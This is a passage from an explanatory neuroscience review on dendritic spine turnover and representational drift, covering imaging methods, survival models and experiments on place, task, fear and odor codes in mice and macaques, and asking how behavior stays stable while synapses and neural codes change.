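# Stable behavior despite synaptic turnover and representational drift in the brain

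## Synapses, neural codes and the problem of stable behavior

In an adult brain, the connections between neurons keep appearing, disappearing and changing size. In many brain regions, the neural activity during a familiar task also changes over days and weeks, even though the animal performs the task as before. Neuroscientists call this change in activity representational drift.

A common example is a mouse running on a treadmill through a virtual T-shaped maze. The color of the walls near the entrance, white or black, indicates which way to turn at the far end for a reward. Once trained, the mouse chooses correctly on more than 90% of trials for weeks. Microscope recordings from its posterior parietal cortex, which the mouse needs for this task, show a sequence of activity on every run, in which some neurons fire near the entrance, others farther along, and others at the turn. A few weeks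 later, a sequence still covers the whole corridor, but largely different neurons make it up. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) described this experiment in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, and Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019) built their review, *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, around it. The problem is to explain how the mouse keeps turning the right way while the neurons active during the task change.

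### Neurons, synapses and codes

Neurons are cells that send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other cells across junctions called synapses. A spike in one neuron makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire, and the size of that effect is the strength of the synapse. Synapses that make firing more likely are called excitatory. In the cortex, most of these sit on dendritic spines, which are protrusions about a thousandth of a millimeter long on the input branches of the receiving neuron. Larger spines tend to have stronger synapses. Researchers can see spines in a living animal with a microscope, so they count spines as a stand-in for synapses, though a synapse can change strength while its spine stays in place.

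A neuron's tuning is how its activity depends on a variable such as a stimulus, a movement or the animal's location. For example, place cells in the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Single neurons are noisy, so the brain probably relies on many at once, and the pattern of activity across them is called the population code. The neurons that receive this pattern turn it into an output, and the rule they follow is called the readout. Experimenters can build an artificial readout, called a decoder, that estimates from recorded activity where the animal is or which way it will turn.

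A readout that adds the activity of two neurons, an illustration Rule and colleagues also use, can give the same output after both neurons change their tuning. If they fire 6 and 4 spikes on Monday, and 3 and 7 in the same spot on Friday, the sum is 10 on both days. If they instead fired 3 and 4 on Friday, the sum would drop to 7, and the output could stay at 10 only if the readout changed too, for instance by counting the first neuron double. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) describes the same two possibilities for a whole population. Either activity changes only in directions that do not affect the output, which together make up the null space of the readout, or the readout adjusts to follow the code.

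### What counts as drift

van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, give a definition that applies to brains and artificial networks alike. A network takes in an input x, turns it into internal activity h, and produces an output y. In their simplified version the activity at each stage is the activity of the stage before, multiplied by the synaptic weights, plus some noise:

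h_l = h_(l−1) · w_l + ε

Drift is a cumulative change in h between two times at which x and y are the same. Learning and forgetting also change h, but they change y too, because performance improves or worsens. A new code for an old task is therefore evidence of drift only if researchers have checked that performance held steady.

The word "cumulative" excludes fluctuations that return to their starting point, such as wandering attention, an hour of increased excitability in a neuron, or a synapse's occasional failure to release its transmitter. Distinguishing these fluctuations from drift takes more than two sessions, because either can make the second session differ from the first. If activity fluctuates around a fixed pattern, the tenth session resembles the first about as well as the fifth does, whereas under drift the resemblance keeps falling as the gap between sessions widens. Van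 der Veldt and colleagues therefore recommend long studies with as many sessions as possible.

Their formal definition also attributes the change in h to a change in synaptic weights, which is probably too narrow. Haimerl and Machens simulated networks with fixed synaptic weights in which only the excitability of the neurons, meaning how much input each one needs before it fires, varied from day to day. When one neuron becomes harder to excite, it inhibits its neighbors less, and they take over some of the stimuli it used to respond to. Their tuning shifts although no synapse has changed. In these simulations the shifts stayed within limits, whereas noisy changes in the weights made tuning drift without limit, so it might be possible to tell the two causes apart with long recordings. Rule and colleagues point out that turnover could also occur without drift, if the brain replaced its components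 without changing what its neurons respond to. Spine turnover and representational drift are separate observations, and how far the first causes the second is an empirical question.

It is hard to keep the input x and the output y constant. In a preprint, *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of fourteen adults who looked freely at images in six sessions over two to four weeks, with some images repeated in later sessions. The longer the gap between two sessions, the more the places where people fixed their gaze differed, so the input to the brain changed even when the image on the screen stayed the same. The output is also hard to keep constant, since an animal can score 90% in a maze every day and still run it a little differently each week.

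Researchers have not settled on their terms either. In The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain*, David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health objects that people use one phrase for quite different systems and processes. He also argues that a brain's job is to adapt, and that unchanging responses may be the wrong thing to expect. The article also reports that about a hundred neuroscientists voted on a set of claims at a meeting on drift at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Five at first attributed drift largely to measurement artifact or weak analysis, but by the end nobody definitely held that view.

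### Following the same spine or cell for weeks

To see spines, researchers make some neurons produce a fluorescent protein and image them with a two-photon microscope. Its laser excites the protein almost only at the point of focus, so scanning that point through living tissue produces a sharp picture well below the surface of the brain. The experimenter either replaces a piece of skull with glass or grinds the bone thin, finds the same branch again at each session, and records which spines remain, which have gone and which are new. The survival fraction is the share of the original spines that remain. The surgery may affect the measured turnover. Early estimates in the cortex ranged from 4% in a month to 40% in eight days, and *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* attributes part of that range to method, since studies using the gentler thinned-skull approach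 tend to find more stable spines.

Calcium imaging uses similar microscopes to record activity. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, and a protein that brightens when it binds calcium makes the firing visible as a flash. Recognizing the same cell the next day is difficult. Driscoll and colleagues identified cells afresh each day by their flashes, matched them across days by position and surroundings, checked the matches by eye and left out the days on which they were unsure. This method misses any cell that stays silent all day, which is a problem when studying whether cells fall silent. Eppler and colleagues avoided this problem in mouse auditory cortex by marking every neuron in red and activity in green, so that silent neurons were still visible. Their images appear in *What memory has to balance*, an article from CRM, a mathematics research center in Barcelona. The scale of such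 work has grown quickly. In the preprint *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) tracked more than 110,000 neurons in four cortical regions over 47 days while mice ran a figure-8 maze.

Implanted electrodes record spikes directly, with much finer timing than calcium signals allow. Researchers assign spikes to neurons by the shape of the electrical signal. If the electrode slips slightly, it may pick up a different cell, which looks just like a change in the original cell's tuning. According to The Transmitter, this worry led many neuroscientists to dismiss the first reports of drift, nearly two decades ago.

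With the cells matched, there are several ways to score how similar two days are. Haimerl and Machens found four in common use:

- Correlate the activity of the whole population on one day with its activity on another, for the same stimulus or place. Identical patterns give 1, unrelated ones about 0.
- Measure how far each neuron's preferred stimulus has moved, for example in degrees of orientation.
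- Count the neurons that have lost their tuning and those that have gained one.
- Train a decoder on one day's activity and test it on another's.

Each score needs a baseline from within a single session, such as a comparison of odd and even trials, because noise would make the match imperfect even without drift. When a decoder fails after two weeks, the brain may still be able to read the code, because its own readout may have adjusted in the meantime or may use a better combination of neurons than a decoder trained on one day can find. In simulations by Haimerl and Machens, decoders trained on a single day did poorly on other days, while one trained across many days worked nearly as well as possible throughout.

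### Two accounts of why behavior lasts

A network's parameters, θ, are all the quantities that determine how it turns an input x into an output y = f(x, θ). Synaptic strengths are the main ones. The output can stay the same for years in two broad ways.

On the fixed-parameter account, the part of θ that carries a disposition keeps the values it had after learning. In *Intrinsic volatility of synaptic connections*, Mongillo, Rumpel and Loewenstein (2017) describe a similar view, which they call the synaptic trace theory of memory, in which a memory can be only as stable as the synapses that store it. On the maintained-function account, θ may end up far from its starting value, as long as f(x, θ) stays nearly the same for the inputs that matter and some process corrects deviations.

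The second account depends on this correction. Rule and colleagues accept that redundancy can absorb a good deal of change, since most random changes in a large population miss the few directions that affect the output. But small errors add up, and Rule and colleagues argue that over long periods something has to correct them. The correction could come from the reward after each correct turn in the maze, from rehearsal during rest, or from error signals that one brain region sends when its input from another differs from its prediction. In *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, Raman and O'Leary (2021) calculated that the best amount of correction is no larger than the disturbance it counteracts, and often smaller.

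Drift in h does not decide between the accounts. The networks of Haimerl and Machens drift even though every synaptic weight is fixed, so all the recordings from the maze are compatible with fixed parameters. Evidence about the parameters themselves is more direct, since the accounts predict different things about them.

The two accounts differ first in how many synapses must persist. If a memory lasts a year, the fixed-parameter account needs a set of synapses, possibly a small one, that lasts a year at roughly constant strength. Such a set could exist if the fraction of surviving synapses levels off above zero, but not if it falls toward zero within weeks, at least for a memory that depends on the region measured. The maintained-function account is compatible with either result. A stable remainder of spines is therefore limited evidence for the fixed-parameter account unless those spines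 carry the memory. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, which compares a model with stable synapses to one with ongoing plasticity, also notes that this evidence is missing and that a direct test would have to spend weeks to months tracking the synapses among the neurons that took part in the learning.

A second test is to destroy exactly the synapses that a period of learning strengthened. The fixed-parameter account predicts a lasting loss of what was learned, and little harm from destroying the same number of other synapses. The maintained-function account also allows an immediate loss, because correction takes time, but it predicts recovery if enough task feedback or intact information elsewhere in the brain remains to guide the repair. Performance over the following days therefore distinguishes the two accounts better than performance in the first hour.

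The accounts also differ on what should happen when practice or feedback stops. If a disposition depends on fixed parameters, it should survive disuse because the parameters need no upkeep. A maintained function should instead decay once nothing corrects it, and Driscoll and colleagues suggested that this happens to associations an animal no longer practices. In a model network in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, performance held up as long as learning continued in the background, but fell when the modelers froze the readout and let the earlier weights drift without a learning signal. The prediction is harder to test in animals, because a mouse kept out of the maze for a month may still rehearse it in its sleep. A skill that survives the break therefore counts against the maintained-function account only if internal rehearsal has also stopped.

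A brain could store the essentials in a core of strong, lasting synapses and correct for turnover in the rest. Van der Veldt and colleagues expect active maintenance to work alongside the passive protection of strong synapses. One reason to expect some mixture is that correction needs a standard, such as a reward signal or a second copy of the memory. That standard must itself last, so either part of it stays fixed or another process maintains it.

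Both accounts apply to any lasting disposition, including values. A value here means a lasting disposition to prefer or pursue some outcomes over others, as when a monkey keeps choosing the object that used to bring it more juice. Most of the experiments instead study where an animal is, what it smells, how it moves, or which cue goes with which turn. In the maze, the experimenters relied on a value, the mouse's appetite for the reward, but did not track how the brain stores it. Applying these results to values therefore means inferring that the brain stores preferences much as it stores memories or skills. That inference could be wrong, because drift differs considerably between brain regions.

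## Repeated imaging of the same synapses

Under the fixed-parameter account, some synapses must last as long as the disposition they support. In the same December 2002 issue of *Nature*, two laboratories published the first studies to follow the spines on the same dendrites (a neuron's input branches) for weeks in the living cortex. About half of the spines survived a month in one study, and about 96% did in the other.

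### Why the first two studies disagreed

The lower estimate comes from Trachtenberg, Chen and colleagues (2002), in *Long-term in vivo imaging of experience-dependent synaptic plasticity in adult cortex*. They implanted a small window over the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers, in mice 6 to 10 weeks old. They then imaged the same branches of layer-5 pyramidal neurons, large excitatory cells deep in the cortex, every day for eight days and less often afterwards. Of the spines visible on any given day, about 17% appeared in only one image, about 23% lasted two to three days on average, and 60% stayed for all eight days. Around day 30, the team looked in three mice for 157 spines that had lasted the first eight days and found 132 (84%). Since 84% of 60% is about 50%, roughly half of all spines survived the month. New spines replaced the lost ones, so spine density stayed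 the same.

Not every new spine has a working synapse. Trachtenberg and colleagues used an electron microscope to reconstruct two of the imaged stretches and found four spines less than a day old. Two had clear synapses, one touched another neuron's output fiber but lacked part of the synaptic machinery, and one had no clear partner. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of dendritic spines in the living brain*, a 2014 review, concludes that most transient spines are failed attempts to form a synapse. Counts of daily spine turnover therefore probably overstate how fast synapses change.

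The higher estimate comes from Wen-Biao Gan's group at New York University, which imaged layer-5 pyramidal neurons in the primary visual cortex through thinned bone. In adult mice, about 96% of the spines remained after a month, and the group estimated a spine half-life of more than 13 months. In young mice, at the age when experience most strongly shapes the visual cortex, about 73% remained.

The two groups studied different brain areas, used different lines of mice and so perhaps different subtypes of layer-5 cell, and reached the brain in different ways. Their animals may also have differed in age. Brain area is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap between their results, because Gan's laboratory later imaged the barrel cortex through thinned bone and found that spines there were also very stable. Age could explain part of the gap, but in that later work even one-month-old mice kept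 73% to 78% of their spines over the following month. The surgery and the choice of cells are therefore the most likely remaining causes. Cell type does affect spine turnover elsewhere in the cortex. *A subpopulation of cortical VIP-expressing interneurons with highly dynamic spines* describes inhibitory neurons whose spines turn over quickly while their average density stays steady.

Experience also changes the rate of turnover. When Trachtenberg and colleagues trimmed every other whisker on one side of a mouse's face, the share of transient spines rose in the barrel cortex and the share of stable ones fell. Turnover did not change in cells outside that area. A survival fraction therefore describes a particular brain area under particular conditions.

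### Spines that appear during learning

In 2009 two groups followed the spines that appear when a mouse learns a movement. One of them, Xu and colleagues, trained mice to reach with a forelimb. According to *The Role of Actin Cytoskeleton in Dendritic Spines*, a 2018 review, new spines grew after the training, and further sessions preferentially stabilized them.

In *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, Yang, Pan and Gan trained mice to stay on a rotating rod that gradually sped up. Two days of training increased spine formation in the motor cortex, but running similar distances on a slow rod did not. More than 75% of the new spines disappeared over the next two weeks. The proportion still present on day 7 correlated strongly with the speed a mouse could manage that day (r = 0.93), whereas the total number of new spines did not (r = −0.13). The loss of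 old spines correlated with performance just as strongly (r = 0.94). These correlations across animals suggest that learning involves both adding and removing connections, but they do not show that the surviving spines hold the skill.

To find out how long spines last, Yang and colleagues measured three things directly:

- In the motor cortex, 2 of 42 spines that had formed during two days of training were still present at least three months later.
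- In the barrel cortex, 2 of 50 new spines were still present after at least five months.
- Of the spines already present in the barrel cortex at four months of age, about 86% survived another five months in standard cages, and about 83% in cages with hanging beads that the experimenters rearranged daily.

The longest interval between two images was 18.5 months. The survival curve combines data from 57 mice and does not follow any one set of spines through life. The team imaged most of the mice only twice because repeatedly thinning the same patch of bone is difficult. The figures for new spines are also very uncertain, since two survivors out of 50 are compatible with a true survival rate of about 0.5% to 14%.

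Yang and colleagues extrapolated beyond 18.5 months by fitting sums of exponential curves to their data. They concluded that about 90% of adult spines have an average lifetime of 90 months in standard cages, or 71 months in enriched ones. These lifetimes describe how slowly the fitted curve falls, since no spine could outlast the mouse, which they assumed lives about 36 months. On the same assumption, 37% to 48% of the spines present at one month of age would remain at the end of life. They also estimated that spines formed during two days of learning and kept for life would make up about 0.04% of all spines, which is still some two million. That estimate relies on a fitted curve for how new spines accumulate.

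Yang and colleagues also tested whether a skill can outlast a substantial loss of spines. They trained mice on the rod at one month of age and tested them again at four months, when about 30% of the original spines had gone. The mice still performed better than untrained ones. Retraining them on the same task produced no significant increase in spine formation, though training them on a new task did. The remaining spines may have been enough to hold the skill, or the brain may have repaired the circuit as spines disappeared.

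### Constant loss or a permanent core

The adult visual cortex kept 96% of its spines for a month. If every spine runs the same risk each month, the fraction left after t months is

S(t) = 0.96^t

and after 24 months it is 0.96^24, or about 38%. On this model no spine is permanent, and in a long enough life the fraction would approach zero.

Now suppose that a fraction p of the spines is permanent, and that the others each survive a month with probability q. Then

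S(t) = p + (1 − p) · q^t

If half of the spines are permanent, q must be 0.92 to give the same 96% after one month. If 90% are permanent, q must be 0.6. All three versions match the one-month measurement exactly, but they lead to very different results later on:

| Months | Constant loss | Half permanent | 90% permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| 5 | 82% | 83% | 91% |
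| 12 | 61% | 68% | 90% |
| 24 | 38% | 57% | 90% |

A two-month study has almost no chance of showing whether all spines are lost at the same constant rate or half of them are permanent. The predicted survival fractions differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, while the standard error with 1,000 spines is about 0.9 points. After five months, the gap is 1.4 points and the standard error is 1.2. The gap clearly exceeds the error only after about a year, when it reaches 7 points. Real studies need even more data because spines on the same neuron or in the same animal do not behave independently.

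Yang and colleagues' mice lost spines more slowly than the one-month figure from the visual cortex would suggest. Their fitted curve for standard cages leaves about 73% of spines after 18.5 months, whereas a constant loss of 4% a month would leave 47%. But the curve contains no permanent spines, only a large group that disappears very slowly, with a lifetime of 90 months. A model in which 70% of spines are permanent and the rest disappear at about 12% a month gives nearly the same values at 5 and 18.5 months. At 36 months it leaves 70% of spines, compared with 60% for the fitted curve. The evidence for a lifelong subset is good if "lifelong" means that many spines probably outlast the mouse, but evidence that any spine is permanent would be much harder to get.

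Spine loss over shorter periods does not fit a single constant rate for all spines. Trachtenberg and colleagues found that about 20% of spines in the barrel cortex disappeared from one day to the next. At that rate, only about 20% would have remained on the eighth day, but 60% did.

Spine loss also slows over time in monkeys. In *Stability and dynamics of dendritic spines in macaque prefrontal cortex*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2022) imaged layer-5 neurons in four macaques aged 3 to 17 years. More than 90% of the spines were still there after one week and 85% after two. About 33% of new spines disappeared in the following week, compared with 6% of older ones. In a 13-year-old animal, 87% of the original spines persisted over four months, whereas a steady loss of 6% a week would have left about 35%. The four-month figure comes from one monkey, but it is hard to reconcile with a uniform risk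 of loss. New spines that survived their first three or four weeks also seemed to become stable.

But four months is a small part of a macaque's life. For the fixed-parameter account to explain a preference that a monkey keeps for years, at least some of these spines would have to survive many times longer than anyone has observed them.

### Faster turnover in the hippocampus

Findings from the hippocampus are harder to reconcile with the fixed-parameter account. A mouse's hippocampus holds new information for only about three to four weeks. In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) used a miniature endoscope to image CA1, one of the main areas of the hippocampus, to find out whether its synapses last about as long. Their data best fit a single population of spines with an average lifetime of one to two weeks. This implies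 that nearly all of the spines disappear within a few weeks, too soon to hold a lasting memory.

Spine lifetimes are harder to measure in the hippocampus than in the cortex, because hippocampal spines sit so close together that an ordinary two-photon microscope often shows two neighbors as one. If one of them disappears, the blurred shape remains and the experimenter wrongly records that spine as surviving. Alzforum's *Synapses Found to Vanish on Same Time Scale as Memories* reports that Attardo and colleagues addressed this by comparing two-photon images with sharper ones from slices of hippocampal tissue. An earlier two-photon study of CA1 found that only a small percentage of spines appeared or disappeared over four-day intervals, according to the review *Multiphoton imaging of hippocampal neural circuits*.

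Pfeiffer, Poll and colleagues (2018), in *Chronic 2P-STED imaging reveals high turnover of dendritic spines in the hippocampus*, used the sharper method in living mice. Their microscope adds a second, ring-shaped laser beam that switches off fluorescence around the point of focus, which improves lateral resolution from 325 nanometers to about 54. They imaged 14 dendrites in three anesthetized mice on days 0, 2 and 4. In the sharper images, 60.8% of the spines survived the four days, compared with 74.9% in ordinary two-photon mode, so blurring had hidden more than a third of the losses.

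If the loss continued at a constant rate, 60.8% over four days would correspond to an average lifetime of about eight days, close to Attardo and colleagues' estimate, and would leave about 14% after 16 days. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, followed CA1 spines for that long. They imaged 17 dendrites in five awake mice every four days and saw 929 spines in all, which they sorted into four groups:

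- 19.7% were persistent, meaning present in every session.
- 17.8% were eliminated, meaning present at the start but gone by the end.
- 16.9% were formed, meaning that they appeared during the study and stayed until the end.
- 45.6% were transient, meaning that they appeared for a time and disappeared again.

About 53% of the spines present on the first day survived the 16 days. The 19.7% figure is lower because it is a share of all 929 spines, many of which did not exist on the first day. The spines present at the start were the persistent and the eliminated ones, together 37.5% of the total, and 19.7/37.5 is about 53%. The true survival rate may be somewhat lower, because some of the spines classed as transient may have been there on the first day, disappeared, and come back before vanishing again.

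The persistent share also depends on how often the spines are imaged. Each extra session can detect more short-lived spines, which increases the total and lowers the persistent percentage even though no additional spines have disappeared. The 60% of stable spines in the barrel cortex and the 19.7% of persistent spines in CA1 are therefore not comparable. With a common denominator, about half of the spines survived 30 days in Trachtenberg and colleagues' barrel cortex data, and at most about half survived 16 days in CA1.

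Rais and Wiegert's estimate of half is still well above the 14% that a constant rate of loss would predict from Pfeiffer and colleagues' data. They used an ordinary two-photon microscope, which probably raised their estimate. Their mice were also awake, which may matter because repeated anesthesia affects spine stability. Loss may also slow once the most fragile spines have gone, as it does in the cortex. Most of this work covers the basal dendrites, which lie near the surface of CA1 and are easiest to reach. *Long-term transverse imaging of the hippocampus with glass microperiscopes* describes a way to follow spines on the apical dendrites too, but the main estimates of lifetime do not yet cover them.

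### A steady total from unsteady synapses

Rais and Wiegert also measured the spines' activity. They made neurons light-sensitive in the CA3 area on the opposite side of the brain, which sends connections to CA1. When they shone light on these neurons, calcium rose in the CA1 spines that received a strong enough signal. This let them test the same synapses every four days.

Of the 929 spines, 175 responded in at least one session. Most of these responded in only one session, while 12.0% responded in two, 4.6% in three and 1.1% in four. Yet the fraction of spines that responded on each dendrite and the average signal across the whole dendrite stayed about the same from session to session.

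One synapse on a dendrite can weaken without much effect if another strengthens, just as the two neurons' spikes still added up to 10. The result fits the maintained-function account, but only at the level of total input. The light activated a large group of CA3 neurons at once, whereas a particular memory presumably depends on particular neurons. A dendrite could receive the same total input from a different set of neurons and respond differently when the animal enters a familiar place.

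Some of the variability may also come from the measurement. Synapses from CA3 often fail to release transmitter, and a weak response can fall below the detection threshold, so a spine that was silent on day 8 may still have been connected.

### Which spines last

Large spines tend to last longer. In the barrel cortex, large mushroom-shaped spines almost always survived the whole experiment. Pfeiffer and colleagues found the same tendency in CA1, where spines present on all three imaging days had a median head volume of 0.03 cubic micrometers, compared with 0.02 for the others. In the macaques, only 2 of 955 newly formed spines were mushroom-shaped, so a spine's size and age are closely connected.

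Spine size matters partly because it correlates with synaptic strength. Rais and Wiegert found that larger spines had larger calcium responses, although the correlation was modest (0.27). Spines that responded to the CA3 input turned over less than those that did not. Even among spines that formed during the study and later vanished, the responsive ones lasted longer. The stimulation itself probably did not stabilize them, because spines in mice that received no light were just as stable overall.

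Small spines may disappear sooner than large ones simply because they have less far to shrink. If every spine grows and shrinks a little at random, a small one tends to reach zero size first. Models of synaptic volatility formalize this idea. Activity may also protect strong synapses.

However, size poorly predicts how long an individual spine will survive. Klimmt, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses in CA1*, followed CA1 spines for 13 days. Long-lived spines were about 1.4 times as large as short-lived ones, but over a 12-day period, a spine at the 75th percentile of size survived on average only 0.67 days longer than one at the 25th.

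Larger spines tend to survive longer, which makes a lasting core of synapses more plausible than the number of surviving spines suggests. Suppose half of the spines on a dendrite survive, the survivors began 1.5 times as large as the others, and strength is proportional to size. The survivors would then account for 60% of the original total strength. A memory that relied mainly on strong synapses could therefore keep most of its synaptic strength even if many spines were lost.

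A new spine's chance of surviving also depends on its position. In *Hotspots of dendritic spine turnover facilitate clustered spine addition and learning*, Frank, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained mice to associate a place with a mild shock and imaged the retrosplenial cortex, which supports memory for places. New spines that formed within 5 micrometers of another new spine had a 67.6% chance of surviving four to six weeks, compared with 49.0% for new spines farther apart. These clustered spines made up only 2.5% of all spines on average, so if they carry the memory, the survival fraction for all spines might not reflect how long the memory's spines last.

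Frank and colleagues also found that mice with more turnover before training learned better afterwards. Mice with only one working copy of the gene *Ccr5* had higher turnover (12.5% compared with 7.6%) and also learned better. The mutation may affect other things, so this does not prove that turnover caused the improvement. Still, it is evidence against the view that turnover is only damage that memories have to withstand. Some turnover may help the brain find useful connections.

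### Inhibitory synapses and learned fear

Spine counts leave out most inhibitory synapses, which also determine when a neuron fires. A change in inhibition could alter the neuron's output even if every excitatory synapse stayed fixed. Klimmt and colleagues labeled inhibitory synapses by attaching a fluorescent protein to gephyrin, a protein on their receiving side, and followed them in six mice for 13 days.

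How long inhibitory synapses lasted depended on where they were. Those present on the dendrites on the first day survived about as well as spines did. Those on the cell body disappeared much faster, lasting almost five days less on average over a 12-day period. The group ruled out that these synapses had moved and been mistaken for new ones. Synapses on the axon initial segment, where a neuron's output fiber begins and spikes start, were far more stable than those on the cell body. Size predicted survival for spines, but not clearly for inhibitory synapses.

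The mice then learned to fear a tone that came shortly before a shock. The training reorganized the inhibitory synapses on the dendrites and stabilized those on the axon initial segment. Learning can therefore make some of a neuron's synapses more changeable and others more stable. The fast turnover on the cell body is a problem for the fixed-parameter account unless those synapses matter little for what the neuron has learned, or new ones take over their role.

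Learned fear is closer to a value than most of the skills in these studies, because the animal comes to treat a neutral sound as a sign of something to avoid. In *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded calcium in individual spines in the frontal association cortex while mice heard a tone the mice had learned to associate with a shock. They then checked over the following days which spines remained.

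Spines that were active during fear learning were more likely to survive, and their neighbors were more likely to disappear. The group inferred this with a statistical model of cause and effect but did not switch individual spines on or off, so some other factor could have driven both the activity and the survival. Some of the mice then went through extinction, in which they heard the tone repeatedly without a shock. Spines whose response to the tone had grown after fear learning now responded less. The same laboratory had earlier found that fear learning removes spines in this area and that extinction adds new ones near where the lost ones had been.

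If the brain stores a fear partly by removing connections, no surviving spine will mark that part of the memory. For that part to last, the sites of the lost spines would have to stay empty, which a survival fraction does not measure. The same problem arises for motor skills, because spine loss correlates strongly with performance on the rotating rod.

### What a surviving spine can show

A spine can survive while its strength changes. Klimmt and colleagues ranked the spines on each neuron by volume and compared the first day's ranking with later ones. The rankings were only moderately consistent over 13 days, so some large spines had become smaller relative to others. Survival fractions therefore give only an upper limit on how much of the original wiring has stayed the same. The proteins inside a lasting spine also turn over, so the spine would need some form of upkeep to persist.

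A lost spine, however, does not always mean a lost connection. Trachtenberg and colleagues sometimes saw two different spines on the same dendrite touch the same swelling on another neuron's output fiber on different days. If both contacts were synapses, a new spine restored the connection between the two neurons. Chen and colleagues found that spines in the macaque cortex appeared and disappeared at the same sites more often than chance would predict. Two neurons can also share several synapses, so they may stay connected when one synapse is lost.

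The images also do not show what a spine stores. Most of these studies imaged whichever spines were visible on a few fluorescent cells, and did not test whether those cells took part in any particular memory. The stable majority of spines could support general functions such as touch or vision while the spines that store a particular preference come and go, or the reverse.

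## Repeated recording of codes for places, odors and sights

Images of spines do not show what a neuron responds to or whether that response lasts. Most studies that recorded the same neurons for weeks have found that responses change cumulatively. Fewer have also checked that the animal's behavior stayed the same.

### Place cells on a familiar track

Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, tracked thousands of neurons in CA1, the area of the hippocampus where most spines seem to disappear within weeks. They trained mice to run back and forth on a straight track and imaged calcium in ten sessions over 45 days. Each day a different subset of cells represented the track, and any two subsets shared only about 15% to 25% of their cells. The shared cells still fired at the same places on the track.

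The set of participating cells changed much more than the places where individual cells fired. Suppose 500 cells represent the track on one day and 100 of them do so again three weeks later. Those 100 still fire in the same places, so a readout based on their original firing locations could still locate the mouse, as long as the cells that had joined since did not distort its estimate. Ziv and colleagues found that the shared cells were enough to preserve an accurate representation of position across weeks.

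There is less evidence about behavior. A mouse running back and forth on a track makes no choice that could be right or wrong, so its running might look the same even if its memory of the track had improved or faded. With harder tasks, it can be difficult to separate drift from learning. In *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed CA1 place cells for up to 56 days and saw thousands of firing locations form, disappear or persist. But the mice were also getting better at navigating the mazes, which may explain some of the change.

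### Parietal cortex during a well-learned task

In the T-maze experiment, by contrast, every trial had a correct turn. Driscoll and colleagues imaged five mice almost daily for about a month, and the mice turned correctly on nearly every trial. They did so from the first few trials of each day, which suggests that they were not relearning the task daily.

The group also tested whether the mice needed the parietal cortex for the task. In separate animals, they used light to activate inhibitory neurons there, which silenced much of the surrounding activity. Performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance, and silencing had a similar effect weeks after the mice had mastered the task. Although the silencing may have spread to neighboring areas, the result makes this one of the best examples of drift in a region that the behavior depends on.

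On any one day, the activity of about 29% of the active neurons predicted the type of trial (white cue and left turn, or black cue and right turn) better than chance. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day they could be identified. Neurons seldom switched their preference from one type of trial to the other. More often, some lost their preference while others gained one. Neurons also gained and lost preferred positions in the maze. After several weeks, a neuron was about as likely to fire near its old position as it would have been if the neurons' identities had been shuffled, but the fraction of neurons with a preferred position stayed the same.

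Small changes in how the mice ran could have produced some of this. To check, Driscoll and colleagues built a statistical model for each neuron that predicted its activity from the mouse's running, its position, the type of trial and the reward. They fitted the model to one day and tested it on others. If only the running had changed, the model should still have worked, because running was one of its inputs, but it usually failed. After about 20 days, a neuron that the model had described well was more likely to have lost or changed its relationship to the task than to have kept it. Only about 7% of neurons kept theirs consistently across gaps of 10 to 20 days.

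Two of the mice then learned two additional wall patterns, each requiring a particular turn. Learning sped up the changes within a session, but the rate of drift from day to day stayed about the same. Neurons that had responded to the old patterns within the previous ten days were more likely than others to start responding to the new ones. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that drift lets the network learn new associations without disrupting old ones. This remains largely a hypothesis because only two mice learned the new patterns.

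### Odors in piriform cortex

The piriform cortex receives signals about smell from the olfactory bulb, and each odor activates its own scattered set of neurons there. Many neuroscientists therefore thought that the piriform cortex identifies the odor an animal is smelling. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, tested whether its responses are stable enough for that. They cemented electrodes to the skulls of six mice and followed 379 neurons for 32 days. Every eight days they presented four or eight odors, seven times each, while the mice performed no task.

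Because electrodes can slip from one cell to another, the group checked in several ways that they were still recording the same neurons. The shape of a neuron's electrical signal on the last day correlated at 0.97 with its shape on the first, compared with 0.31 between different neurons on the same day. The neurons moved only about 3.5 micrometers relative to the electrodes, less than half the usual distance between a neuron and the one with the most similar signal.

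Their responses to odors changed anyway. The strength of a neuron's response to an odor on some trials explained 94% of the variation in its strength on other trials on the same day (R² = 0.94). That share fell to 52% after eight days, 31% after 16 and 8% after 32. Only 2.8% of neurons responded stably to the whole set of odors. The fraction of neurons that responded to an odor hardly changed, so the population had not simply become less responsive.

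Schoonover and colleagues measured the speed of drift by treating the average response to an odor as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron, then finding the angle between arrows from different days. An angle of 0° means the patterns are the same, and 90° means they are unrelated. After they subtracted the variation within a day, the angle grew by about 1.3° a day, and a fitted curve leveled off at 89.4°.

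#### An odor the mice had learned to fear

Passive smelling gives no measure of behavior, so the group ran another experiment with five mice. They paired one odor with a foot shock eight times and presented another odor eight times without a shock. From the next day until the end of the experiment, the mice tried to escape from the first odor but not from the others. The code for the feared odor drifted at 1.2° a day, about as fast as the codes for neutral odors (1.0°).

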